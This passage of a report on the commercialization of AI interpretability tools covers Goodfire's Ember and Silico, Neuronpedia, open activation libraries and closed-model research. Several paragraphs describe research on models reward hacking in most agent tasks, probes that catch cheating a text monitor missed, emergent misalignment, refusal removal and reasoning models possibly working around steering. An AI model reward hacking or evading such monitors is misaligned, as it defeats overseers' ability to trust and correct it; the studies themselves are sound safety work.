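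Features could also serve as inputs to ordinary classifiers. Goodfire trained a small decision tree to judge the sentiment of financial text from three features of Llama 3.1 8B, which it labeled "partial ownership stakes," "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". A person can follow each of the tree's decisions, and it was right 75 percent of the time, but that accuracy is hard to interpret without the score of a simple alternative such as counting words, which did well in *AxBench*.

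Goodfire's first partners included the Japanese technology company Rakuten, the AI safety group Apollo Research, and Haize Labs, which tests models for weaknesses. They used Ember to improve scores on safety tests, study how models handle personal information, and look for scientific knowledge in specialized models. By April 2025, Goodfire was describing Ember as a platform for many kinds of AI models.

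### The dictionaries Goodfire gave away

When Goodfire launched Ember, it promised to release the underlying dictionaries within weeks, and it did so 18 days later. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* confirms that these are the same dictionaries that powered Ember. They cover only layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B model.

Goodfire could release the dictionary and still sell its service because the dictionary alone doesn't replace the service. Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than one 80-gigabyte processor can hold, and a user also needs code to read and edit the activations at layer 50. Ember's customers paid Goodfire to handle that work. They also got the feature labels, which Goodfire left out of the download. The company prepared notebooks to help researchers start, but it wrote many of them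 for Ember, so the free release also advertised the service.

Goodfire gave away more in April 2025, when it released two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. One covers general reasoning and the other mathematics. Few independent researchers can run a model that large, since its weights alone would fill nine 80-gigabyte processors at one byte per parameter. Goodfire also released databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly, so that people without the hardware could still study what the features respond to. It released the custom dataset it used for the general dictionary, and the dataset it used for mathematics was already public.

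Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for the reasoning dictionary and replaced it on April 17. Anyone who downloaded the file before then and never checked back could still be using it. A hosted service would have switched every user to the correct file at once, but its operator could also make a change like that without telling anyone.

The releases also differ in their licenses. Goodfire's Llama dictionaries carry Meta's conditions, which don't apply to the R1 dictionaries because R1 is DeepSeek's model.

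Goodfire also published what it had learned about steering R1. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two problems the company's researchers had not met in models that don't reason at length before answering. One was that Goodfire's usual method, steering from the first token of the response, failed with R1. Steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95 percent of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay," and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt.

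The other problem appeared when the researchers steered a feature too strongly. Most models become fixated on the feature and then incoherent. With some features, R1 first went back to its original behavior and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 detects its own confusion and corrects course, as it does when a line of reasoning fails, but the researchers had not yet tested this systematically. If the hypothesis holds for reasoning models in general, steering them away from a bad behavior such as dishonesty could be harder than it looks, because they might work around the change.

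Anthropic released its method and code but kept its dictionaries for Claude private. Goodfire worked on models that anyone can download, so it could release the dictionaries, but it kept the labels, the engine and its staff's experience to itself. Adam Kruger's Light of Baldr, a much smaller company with no comparable service to protect, also released its dictionaries but had labels for very few features.

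### What users kept after the API closed

Goodfire gave no reason for the deprecation. Its notice did not name Ember, but Ember was the API through which it offered its dictionaries. The service was about 14 months old.

The dictionary weights remained usable after the deprecation because users already had copies. Researchers without the hardware to run a 70B model could use Neuronpedia, which had begun hosting the 70B dictionary in November 2025, three months before the deprecation, in response to what it called popular demand. Users could enter their own text, see which features activated, and, from November 22, steer the model. A July 2026 copy of Neuronpedia's *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf* page still shows the features and a search box for new text.

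Neuronpedia could do this only because Goodfire had released the weights. If Goodfire had offered access only through its API, everything built on those features would have depended on the company's plans.

The hosted version offers less than Ember did. At launch, one request could contain up to four prompts of 256 tokens each, so processing a million tokens took nearly a thousand requests. The announcement covered the 70B dictionary but not the one for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can run that smaller model themselves on a single good GPU, but they have to supply their own feature labels.

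Goodfire's labels were the clearest loss. The company had worked on them more than most. For the preview, it tested whether a label could distinguish its feature from the ten features with the most similar labels. A language model was given the label and four texts, and had to pick the one that activated the feature. Goodfire repeated this ten times per feature, and random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Goodfire concluded from the results that the labels separated even similar features.

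Neuronpedia wrote new labels with its own procedure, and some are poor, such as the string of unrelated words it gave feature 45033. But anyone can download all of Neuronpedia's labels, so they will still be available if the site closes, unlike Goodfire's labels, which did not outlast Ember.

Goodfire's published description of its sentiment classifier names the classifier's three features by label. To rebuild it exactly, a researcher needs to know which directions in the dictionary had those labels, and the labels were available through Ember. Without them, the researcher could run financial texts through Llama 3.1 8B and find features that separate good news from bad. This would probably produce a working classifier, but it might use different features, so nobody could tell whether a difference in accuracy came from the method or the features.

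Steering experiments are harder to repeat because the result depends on several settings that the weights don't contain. Suppose a paper reports steering a feature at half strength. On the preview's scale, this means half of $h_{\max}$, the feature's strongest activation in Goodfire's own sample of texts. If that maximum was 10, half strength is 5, but another researcher whose sample reaches only 8 would set the feature to 4. Ember also usually began steering at the first token of the response, so a tool that steers the prompt as well could give a different result. Auto Steer adds another unknown because Ember chose the features and strengths automatically.

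Small differences in steering strength can affect whether a result replicates. In *Thinking in Silico*, a summer 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's co-founder and chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said that users of Ember found that too little steering did nothing, too much produced gibberish, and only a narrow range in between worked. Balsam attributes this to Ember moving activations along a straight line, when some concepts lie along curves. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the middle, where there is no day. A researcher who misses Ember's setting by 20 percent could therefore leave the working range and wrongly conclude that the original result was false.

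Researchers can still repeat a paper's experiments from the open weights if the paper recorded each feature's number, the raw activation value and the token where steering began. If it gave only a label and an Ember setting, they can repeat the experiments approximately at best. Researchers who use hosted services can keep their work repeatable by recording the raw numbers, if the service shows them.

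### Silico

By May 2026, Goodfire had begun offering Silico, its current product, at first to customers who requested access. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model and returns the results. The company built it for its own researchers and decided to sell it after seeing how much faster they worked with it.

Ember's users chose a feature and changed it, while Silico's users ask a question, such as why a model fails on a certain kind of input, and the agent decides which tools to apply. It breaks the question into parts, writes and runs code on a cluster of GPUs, tests its own hypotheses and reports back. The user can inspect the code and the evidence behind each result. Balsam compares the user to a professor who supervises a hundred graduate students.

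Silico also works on a much wider range of models than Ember. Ember offered two Llama models that Goodfire had prepared, while Silico's customers can connect their own, including biology and robotics models. Goodfire offers to look for problems such as undertrained parts of a model, spurious correlations learned from the data, and predictions that rest on the wrong evidence.

Other companies' coding agents can also run experiments, but Balsam argued that Goodfire's was worth paying for because its infrastructure can train and interpret models with more than a trillion parameters, its interface is built for checking results, and the agent can work on a question for days. He also claimed that it has better "research taste" because Goodfire's researchers wrote its prompts and tools by hand. He said users had told Goodfire the same thing, though he hoped to find a way to measure it.

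Cameron Berg, a researcher who tested Silico before its launch, used it to study whether models notice when someone inserts a concept into their activations. The models seemed unable to detect the insertion, but they often identified the concept correctly when asked which one it was. Another user repaired a model that had started every answer with the same token after reinforcement learning, by editing its weights instead of repeating the training. At a one-day event, Goodfire's staff used Silico to build, among other things, a classifier for biological risks that Balsam calls state of the art, in a niche field. These reports come from Goodfire and its early users, and they show the range of uses better than how often the agent is right.

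Silico users can share their projects, and others can copy a project and take it in a new direction. This makes some of Silico's output public, but only people with access to the platform can continue a project there.

### What a seat costs

A seat costs $1,000 a month, or companies can hire Goodfire's researchers to work on their models directly. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, says in his introduction to the interview that such projects can easily reach seven figures.

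The monthly fee buys a pool of credits that covers the agent's language model and GPU time. Balsam estimated that the pool is enough for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, which works out at about $23 to $46 each. He wanted to double the number of experiments within a month or two. Customers with their own cluster pay Goodfire for the subscription but not for computing. He said the company was not making significant money at this price, and he hoped to lower it as the agents came to use fewer tokens.

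For a group of five researchers, the full price is:

$$5 \times 12 \times \$1{,}000 = \$60{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

Goodfire offered all customers half price for the first two months, which would reduce the first-year price to $55,000. Customers that exceed their allotment might pay more, because the platform's contract allows extra charges. For a company that trains its own models, $55,000 is a small expense, but it is a serious one for a university laboratory, which can run circuit-tracer on a free Google Colab processor.

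Silico comes with some restrictions. At the time of the interview, its agents ran only on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with Goodfire's own safeguards on top of those companies'. Balsam said that Goodfire would let a user remove the part of an 8-billion-parameter model that makes it refuse requests, because the result would harm nobody, but would not allow the same experiment on a highly capable model with trillions of parameters. Safety researchers who want to study how well the largest open models keep their safeguards may therefore have to negotiate with Goodfire or use other tools.

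### What a Silico customer keeps

The February closure is also relevant to Silico, because its customers again rent access. A June 2026 version of Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* forbids customers to copy, modify or reverse engineer the platform. When the contract ends, customers must stop using Silico, delete every copy they have of Goodfire's intellectual property, and confirm in writing that they have done so. Under the terms, that property includes the probes, diagnostics, templates and workflows that Goodfire provides.

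Under Goodfire's terms, customers own their models, their data and their "workflow data", which covers their prompts, the agent's actions and the resulting reports. They grant Goodfire a permanent license to use the workflow data to improve and sell the platform, as long as doing so doesn't identify them or reveal their confidential information. A customer whose subscription ended would keep its reports but lose access to the agent that produced them.

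The contract offers some protection against a sudden closure. Goodfire may change the platform at any time, but it promises that during the current term it won't materially reduce the core functions a customer has bought. The promise doesn't cover pilot or beta features, which Goodfire can withdraw at any time. Goodfire's liability is limited to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

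A Silico experiment could be easier to repeat than an Ember one because the user can see the code. A group that publishes its code gives others a fair chance of checking its results. If the code relies on Goodfire's own tools, though, outsiders will need those tools or a substitute. The agent also may not take the same path twice, because Goodfire sends each task to whichever language model it considers best at the time.

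### Discounts and grants for safety researchers

When Silico went on general sale, Labenz wrote that Goodfire would soon introduce special prices and grants for safety and alignment researchers. By summer 2026, researchers could already apply, particularly those in AI safety and the life sciences, Balsam said in the interview. Successful applicants would get access for "at least some period of time", but the company was still working out details such as the size and length of the grants. The half-price offer was open to everyone, not just safety researchers.

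In mid-September, the menu on Goodfire's website linked to Silico, its pricing, and access for researchers. By November 10, those links were gone and the menu had an invitation to talk to the team. The change may only be a redesign, and it is weak evidence about whether Goodfire still sells seats or awards grants. But it makes the price harder to find for anyone planning a research budget.

### What Goodfire publishes now

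Balsam says Goodfire has published nearly all of its research, and the company has kept publishing since Silico went on sale. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examines models that cheat, for example by copying a known solution from memory instead of solving the problem. The researchers found cheating in 50 to 96 percent of attempts across three leading open models and three tests of AI agents. They compared average activations on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies cheating. Probes on the activations then caught cases that another language model missed when it read the agent's reasoning.

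This kind of release needs no feature dictionary. The models have open weights and the method is old, so another group can build a similar detector by following the paper. Developers of closed models would have to build their own, with or without Goodfire's paid help.

Goodfire's latest work questions whether interpretability needs trained dictionaries at all. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because many respond to unrelated kinds of text. Tigges and colleagues argue that this impression comes partly from looking at weak activations, which have little effect. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

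They then looked at what each neuron does when it fires strongly, by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Research agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test because the comparison is with random text, and the descriptions were a less complete guide to the neuron's exact values. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, they repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

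Balsam described a case that shows how this could help a customer who wants to fix a model. Several models say yes when asked whether a person who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. One of Goodfire's researchers traced the answer to a single neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks. Turning it up corrected the answer, and Balsam reported no side effects.

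If neurons work as well as Tigges and colleagues believe, feature dictionaries, one of the main things a company can withhold, become less important. Separately trained dictionaries for one model differ, but everyone who downloads Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gets the same neurons in the same order. Good descriptions of those neurons are still scarce, and Goodfire has put its own in an online atlas. Ember's labels were once online too, so researchers who plan to build on the atlas would be wise to save a copy of whatever they use.

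## Does commercialization split the shared tools into incompatible pieces?

Neuronpedia could host Goodfire's 70B dictionary because the file was compatible with a system that many research groups already used. People who worry about fragmentation expect fewer tools to be compatible as more companies build their own.

Fragmentation could cause three problems. Several organizations could each spend months building the same software. Their tools could use different formats, so that a script or dictionary made for one doesn't work with another. The tools could also give different numbers for the same model and text, so that researchers can't compare results. All three have happened, but many of the examples come from open, noncommercial projects.

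### Neuronpedia as a shared reference

Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Players of a video game on the site submitted more than 10,000 explanations of what neurons respond to, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game addressed only one narrow research question, so Lin closed it in early 2024 and began building tools for researchers. Neuronpedia opened its API that March.

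When Neuronpedia became open source in March 2025, it had four terabytes of data covering 11 models and more than 60 million features. The collection has since grown a lot. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, reported more than 64 million SAE and transcoder features for the Gemma 3 models alone. By November 2026, Neuronpedia also covered 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37.

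Each feature on Neuronpedia has an address made up of a model, a source and a number. For example, `gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232` is feature 4232 in the 16,384-feature Gemma Scope dictionary for attention outputs at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Citing the full address lets researchers know they are discussing the same feature, since feature 4232 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 4232 in another.

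Anyone can fetch a feature's labels, example texts and activations through Neuronpedia's API. Its *API and Exports* also offers bulk downloads of whole dictionaries. In March 2026 these covered only some of the SAEs, and the team prepared others on request, usually within 48 hours. Researchers can also contribute data from their own dictionaries by exporting the activations and labels with Neuronpedia's tools. The team adds these to the public collection, and other people can then load them into private copies of the site.

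Neuronpedia consists of separate services, such as the website and the inference server that runs the models. A team can keep the website and connect its own inference server if that server follows Neuronpedia's published specification for requests and replies. A company could study a private model this way, and the MIT license would let it keep its changes to the code secret. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source projects, counted 98 forks (copies) of Neuronpedia's repository in April 2026. The count is a poor measure of how many rival versions exist, because developers also fork a repository to propose changes to the original.

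### SAELens, TransformerLens and NNsight

*Interpreto* (2025), which introduces its own library, groups open tools by whether they access a model's internals, learn features, interpret those features, or benchmark the results. Most of the overlap is among tools that access internals, because every project needs activations and each kind of model stores them differently.

SAELens, Decode's library for training and loading feature dictionaries, supports several designs, including JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, so the same function loads Google's dictionaries and Chanin's. Decode also runs Neuronpedia, which makes it easier to keep it compatible with SAELens.

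TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created, lets researchers read and change activations under the same names in every model. Until 2026, its developers did this by rewriting each family of models into one common implementation. A script written for one model worked on the others, but each new family took a lot of work, and any difference from the original model could cause errors. Version 2 supported only about two dozen families.

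NNsight, from a team led from Northeastern University, leaves the original model in place. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and writes a few lines of ordinary Python that set three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then answers "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight first records these lines as an intervention graph, which lists the internal values to read, what to compute from them and where to put the results. It then carries out those steps while the model runs.

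Because the graph is separate from the model, a researcher can save it as a file or send it to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service built by the same team, runs these graphs on large open models that it keeps loaded. Users send their graphs to NDIF by adding `remote=True` to their code. Many people can share one copy of a model, and only the graph and the requested results need to travel over the network. In the team's tests, experiments on models with at least 3 billion parameters ran faster on NDIF than on a dedicated machine, and users didn't have to wait for the model to load.

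Researchers have little reason to choose between these libraries on speed when the model is small. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with four open libraries, NNsight, TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit. Each took between 0.33 and 0.36 seconds, although TransformerLens needed three to five times as long as the others to load the model. The team recommends choosing by features and ease of use.

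### Incompatibility among open projects

The libraries became hard to combine without any commercial pressure. Most open models have code in Transformers, a free library from the company Hugging Face, and each model family's code uses its own names. The layers of GPT-2 are at `model.transformer.h` and those of Llama at `model.model.layers`, so a script for one fails on the other. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, calls this "fragmentation". Researchers had to accept the limits of one tool or maintain separate code for different models.

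Version 4.54 of Transformers caused a worse problem than naming differences, which at least produce an error message. The layers of Qwen and Llama models had returned a bundle of items with the activations first, but in this version they returned the activations alone. A script that asked for the first item would therefore get only the activations for the first text in the batch, and might carry on without any warning. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. The nnterp library, which adds uniform names on top of NNsight for more than 50 models, tests each model when it loads and caught the change on the first day.

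TransformerLens also used to change models' activations without changing their predictions. By default, it centered the weights that write to the residual stream. If a model's activations at one token were (5, 3, 1), centering would subtract their average, 3, and leave (2, 0, −2). This has no effect on GPT-2's output, because the model subtracts the average anyway before each component reads the activations. But an SAE reads the residual stream before that step. If it was trained on the original activations, the centered ones would be unlike its training data, and its feature values would be wrong.

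*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced in April 2026 that the library had stopped rewriting models. The library now wraps the Hugging Face version, as NNsight does, and leaves the weights unprocessed unless the user asks for the old behavior. The change raised the number of supported model families to 48. It also means that the same script can give different internal values in different versions of the library, so a paper has to state which version it used.

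Even reading a value inside a model can slightly change its output. A GPU often combines several steps and keeps the numbers between them at 32-bit precision. If a tool saves one of those numbers, the GPU may have to round it to 16 bits first. In the usual 16-bit format, numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so 1.003 becomes 1. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) checked this at many points in a small Qwen model. Most readings left the output exactly the same, but reading two of the attention layer's inputs changed it. They could not read the attention scores because the fast attention code never stores them separately.

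### Why a trillion-parameter model strains these tools

Interpretability researchers have long studied models well behind the best available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Better open models existed, so part of the reason is probably that large models are hard to run and their internals are even harder to examine.

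Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains what this takes for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. The company wanted to train an SAE on activations from one layer, and estimated that it needed 3 billion tokens of text. At 100 tokens per second, a plausible speed for simple research code, collecting them would take 347 days. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second on one node, a machine with eight GPUs:

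$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000}{14{,}000} \approx 214{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 60 \text{ hours}$$

Ten nodes finished the job in about six hours. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token.

Goodfire got this speed by modifying SGLang, an open source inference engine. Such engines get their speed from shortcuts that make activations hard to collect. One shortcut joins unrelated texts into a single long list to keep the GPUs busy. If an engine joins texts of 700, 200 and 1,100 tokens, the collecting software has to work out that the activation in position 800 belongs to the 100th token of the second text. The engine also cuts long texts into chunks, so one document's activations arrive in several batches. And it splits the model over eight GPUs, each of which may hold only part of an activation at a given moment.

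Goodfire avoided some of these difficulties by collecting the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results, so it never had to assemble the pieces itself. It also ran the model only on existing text, because training an SAE doesn't require the model to generate anything new. Processing existing text is much faster than generating it, since the model can handle all the tokens at once, and it let the engineers leave out support for the prerecorded GPU instructions that engines use mainly during generation.

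The remaining problem was moving the data, since most of the speed would be lost if the GPUs waited while each batch went to disk. Goodfire's version quickly copies the activations to reserved memory on the same GPU and saves a small record of their location. A separate CPU process reads the record and moves the data while the model keeps running. Another process sorts the activations by text and writes them to disk.

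Goodfire used the resulting SAE to steer Kimi's reasoning as the model produced it. Its post mentions no public repository for the modified engine. Another team could follow the design, which the post explains in detail, but would have to write and test the code itself.

### The open engines of 2026

Several open alternatives for large models appeared in 2026. IBM released *vLLM.hook*, a plug-in for vLLM, the other leading open source engine. It lets users read and change activations and attention patterns, and IBM presents it as a basis for safety checks as well as research.

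vLLM-Lens, another plug-in for the same engine, came out in April. Alan Cooney developed it, and the UK government publishes it. Its developers tested it by having Facebook's OPT-30B model answer 1,000 prompts while the tool collected activations from one layer. They reported that it was 8.1 times as fast as plain Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20 percent slower than vLLM running without collecting activations.

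These figures were already going out of date when the developers published them. They had tuned vLLM-Lens on their test cluster, and they noted that a forthcoming version of NNsight matched its speed on one GPU, though it took 1.9 times as long on four. The more lasting advantage of vLLM-Lens is that it can spread a model over several machines. It ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs. The tradeoff is that it reads and changes only the residual stream, and its documentation refers people who want more flexibility to NNsight or TransformerLens.

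Decode's interp-engine, from August 2026, also builds on vLLM but gives access to all 34 of its standard points. In a side-by-side run of the Jacobian lens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it finished about seven times as fast as Transformers and gave the same output. Lin reports checking more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability engines. His team helped fix the errors these checks found in other engines, and the scripts are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

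The speed claims for the two engines don't show which is faster, because the developers tested different models on different tasks. The speed of the baseline, plain Transformers, also depends heavily on how well the tester set it up.

| Tool | Maker | Runs models with | What users can read or change | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | volunteers and funded maintainers | Transformers | standard points in 48 model families | yes |
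| NNsight | NDIF team | Transformers, vLLM or NDIF's servers | almost any internal value | yes |
| vLLM.hook | IBM | vLLM | activations and attention patterns | yes |
| vLLM-Lens | UK government | vLLM | residual stream | yes |
| DMI-Lib | University of Maryland | Transformers or vLLM | many points, reading only | yes |
| interp-engine | Decode | vLLM by default | 34 standard points | yes |
| Goodfire's engine | Goodfire | SGLang | residual stream | none named |

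### How much of the duplication comes from companies

Six of the seven tools in the table are open, yet they overlap heavily. IBM and the UK government released plug-ins for the same engine within a few months of each other. This is partly because researchers want different things. A team that screens thousands of conversations for lies needs speed and can manage with the residual stream, while a team that studies how attention works needs flexibility more. Academic habits probably also contribute, since a new system makes a publishable paper and an improvement to someone else's usually doesn't. *TDHook* (2025), for example, presents one more open framework as combining the abilities of several earlier ones. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) justifies its system by citing a combination of abilities that earlier ones lacked.

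Companies add to the duplication. Since at least 2021, Anthropic has had a private system called Garçon for looking inside large models. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it lets researchers run any code, so users can't safely share a model and each needs a separate copy. Goodfire built its own engine and its own version of circuit tracing.

Goodfire's private code leaves other people to repeat some of its work, as the Maryland system DMI-Lib illustrates. DMI-Lib has nearly the same design, with reserved GPU memory, small records that describe each saved value, and a background process that moves the data. Yu and colleagues wrote 11,000 lines of code to build it. Public code from Goodfire would have spared them only some of this work, because Goodfire modified one engine for one purpose and the Maryland team wanted a tool that works with several engines. DMI-Lib also supports the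 prerecorded GPU instructions that Goodfire left out, and it slows the model by at most 6.8 percent during bulk text processing.

Duplicate tools are less wasteful when they are open, because people can compare them. Lin's team found errors in other engines by running them, and the vLLM-Lens developers could measure their tool against NNsight. If Goodfire's engine sometimes attached an activation to the wrong token, outsiders couldn't check for the error unless the company published some of its activations. Kimi's weights are open, so they could recompute the same activations with vLLM-Lens, but they would need Goodfire's to compare them with.

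Ember is the clearest case of a commercial decision leaving researchers with unusable work. When Goodfire deprecated the service, researchers had code written for an API with no equivalent elsewhere. For dictionaries, engines and file formats, commercialization seems to explain only a small part of the fragmentation so far. Differences between host models and between engines explain more of it, and would exist even if no company sold interpretability tools.

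### What pulls the tools together

Since the start of 2026, the main libraries have become more alike. TransformerLens and NNsight now both work on the Hugging Face version of a model, so differences between a rewritten model and the original no longer separate the two libraries. In January, Chanin and colleagues announced that circuit-tracer could use NNsight to run any Transformers model if the user supplies a short mapping of its parts. In April, Lin and colleagues reported that circuit-tracer could also load a set of transcoders trained at Meta, after Hanna and a Meta researcher added support for the transcoders' design.

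Attribution graphs have a common format because a company made the first ones. Neuronpedia wrote a specification for graph files based on Anthropic's original data, and its website checks uploaded files and lists any errors. Michael Kenney then built a tool that looks for recurring patterns in any graph in this format, without needing anyone's permission or a separate converter for each source.

Compatible copies can also be useful. In May and June 2025, a team at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany ran its own version of NDIF and gave 16 researchers in seven European countries access to it (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025, *eDIF*). The pilot used eight GPUs, and researchers sent experiments through NNsight as they would with the American service. Traffic peaked at more than 700 requests in one day. Downloads of activations were slow, and models spread over several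 GPUs sometimes crashed. But experiments written for one service could run on the other if it had the same model, so the copy added capacity without splitting the community.

Neuronpedia's choice of engine shows how easily such arrangements change. In January 2026, it used NNsight for several of its largest models, including Llama 3.3 70B. By August, it had moved all its production work to interp-engine. Visitors could use the same pages and feature addresses throughout, because the website doesn't depend on a particular engine.

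Shared tests make results easier to compare. SAELens now includes SynthSAEBench, a set of 16,000 artificial features whose true directions are known. Developers can train a new SAE design on it and measure how many of the features the SAE recovers. Chanin has published scores for five designs and plans to add others as they appear.

AI coding agents could make the shared tools either less or more likely to split. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft the code connecting a new model family to TransformerLens, which would make it easier to keep one library up to date. But agents also make it cheap to build a new tool from scratch. Lin and colleagues write that building an interpretability application now often takes a few dollars and a good prompt, and that these applications are hard to find and organize, so they launched a public directory of tools and papers.

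Closed models remain outside these shared arrangements. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could offer the kind of access NNsight provides to a closed model without releasing its weights, and they invite commercial developers to do so. Researchers could then run the same experiment on Claude and Llama with nearly the same code.

### A few people maintain the shared tools

The January 2026 newsletter has five authors, each the main developer of a shared tool: Chanin (SAELens), Hanna (circuit-tracer), Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman (NNsight), Dumas (nnterp) and Lin (Neuronpedia). A company that hired two or three of them for other work could considerably slow development of the shared tools without closing any code.

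Nanda stopped working on TransformerLens, and Bryce Meyer became its main developer. In 2025 Meyer asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, to make the library work with any model. He requested $10,000 for two months of his own time and $3,000 for an assistant, and estimated that $30,000 would cover the rest of the year. By then, more than 500 public code repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta's researchers and Apollo Research. Nanda paid for the first two months, and Meyer later reported funding for full-time work until the end of the year.

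Meyer then needed to step back. Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with him before but had been contributing only since the fall of 2025, took over in February 2026 and released version 3.0 two months later. The new version couldn't yet split a model over several GPUs. Larson also plans to remove the old way of loading models in the next major release, so anyone whose code depends on it would have to rewrite that code or stay on an old version.

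Neuronpedia has a similar bottleneck. When Lin open-sourced the code in 2025, he said his team spent so much time adding each new research project that the approach didn't scale. He hoped researchers would write the technical parts and leave the interface and hosting to his team, but he expected the team to do most of the work in the near term. He thought the biggest risk was that the code would be too poorly documented for others to use.

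## Are findings being kept behind products and contracts?

If Goodfire keeps an engine private, another team can write its own, but a private finding is harder to replace because outsiders may not know it exists. A laboratory can train a dictionary on its own closed model and publish only a description. A company can do research under a client contract that limits what the company may publish. People who build a product can learn effective methods and never write them down for anyone else.

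### Dictionaries for closed models

In June 2024, OpenAI published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues. They had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens of text. OpenAI released the paper, the training code, a set of dictionaries for the much older GPT-2 Small, and a website where people could browse features from both models. It did not release the weights of the GPT-4 dictionary or of GPT-4 itself.

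Gao and colleagues also tested how much of GPT-4 the dictionary captured. When they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that measurement. But OpenAI published this unflattering result, so it does not seem to have withheld the weights to hide a failure.

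Outsiders could not examine GPT-4 without the weights, but they could still use most of the method. Gao and colleagues recommended the TopK design, and the Fudan team used it for Llama 3.1 8B four months later. EleutherAI's sparsify library uses the same method.

OpenAI had a reason to withhold the dictionary's weights regardless of what the features mean. Each feature's direction has as many entries as the activations it describes, so publishing the dictionary would have revealed the width of GPT-4's residual stream, a number OpenAI treats as confidential. Earlier in 2024, Carlini and colleagues worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of OpenAI's commercial models, through the ordinary API, and OpenAI asked them not to publish it.

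Outside groups can also check only part of a later OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o to give bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, and it began to behave badly in unrelated areas. A dictionary for GPT-4o contained a "toxic persona" feature that largely controlled the change. Other groups can train an open model on bad advice and see whether its behavior changes in the same way, but they can't look for that feature in GPT-4o.

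Anthropic has gone furthest in showing outsiders its results on a commercial model. In May 2024, it let the public chat for about a day with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its later releases, the circuit-tracing graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the code for open models, included no feature dictionaries for Claude.

Google has released no dictionaries for Gemini either, but its researchers publish some of what they learn from it. In early 2026, Kramár and colleagues described probes that look for misuse in Gemini's activations and reported that probes trained on short texts often fail on long ones. That finding helps anyone who builds probes. The probes themselves would be of little use to others because they work only on Gemini's activations.

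All three companies therefore publish methods and selected results, and none publishes a dictionary for a model it sells. The selection is a bigger problem than the missing dictionaries, because readers of a paper about Claude or GPT-4o see the features the researchers chose to discuss and can't tell how typical they are. Visitors to Neuronpedia, by contrast, can open features at random and soon find unclear ones.

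### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

A company can also give outsiders access while controlling what information they take out. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations: METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire.

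The page description of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents Goodfire and three others as independent evaluators of OpenAI's models and safeguards. Goodfire's role differs from the others'. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to examine the inside of OpenAI's models for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. OpenAI says Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses.

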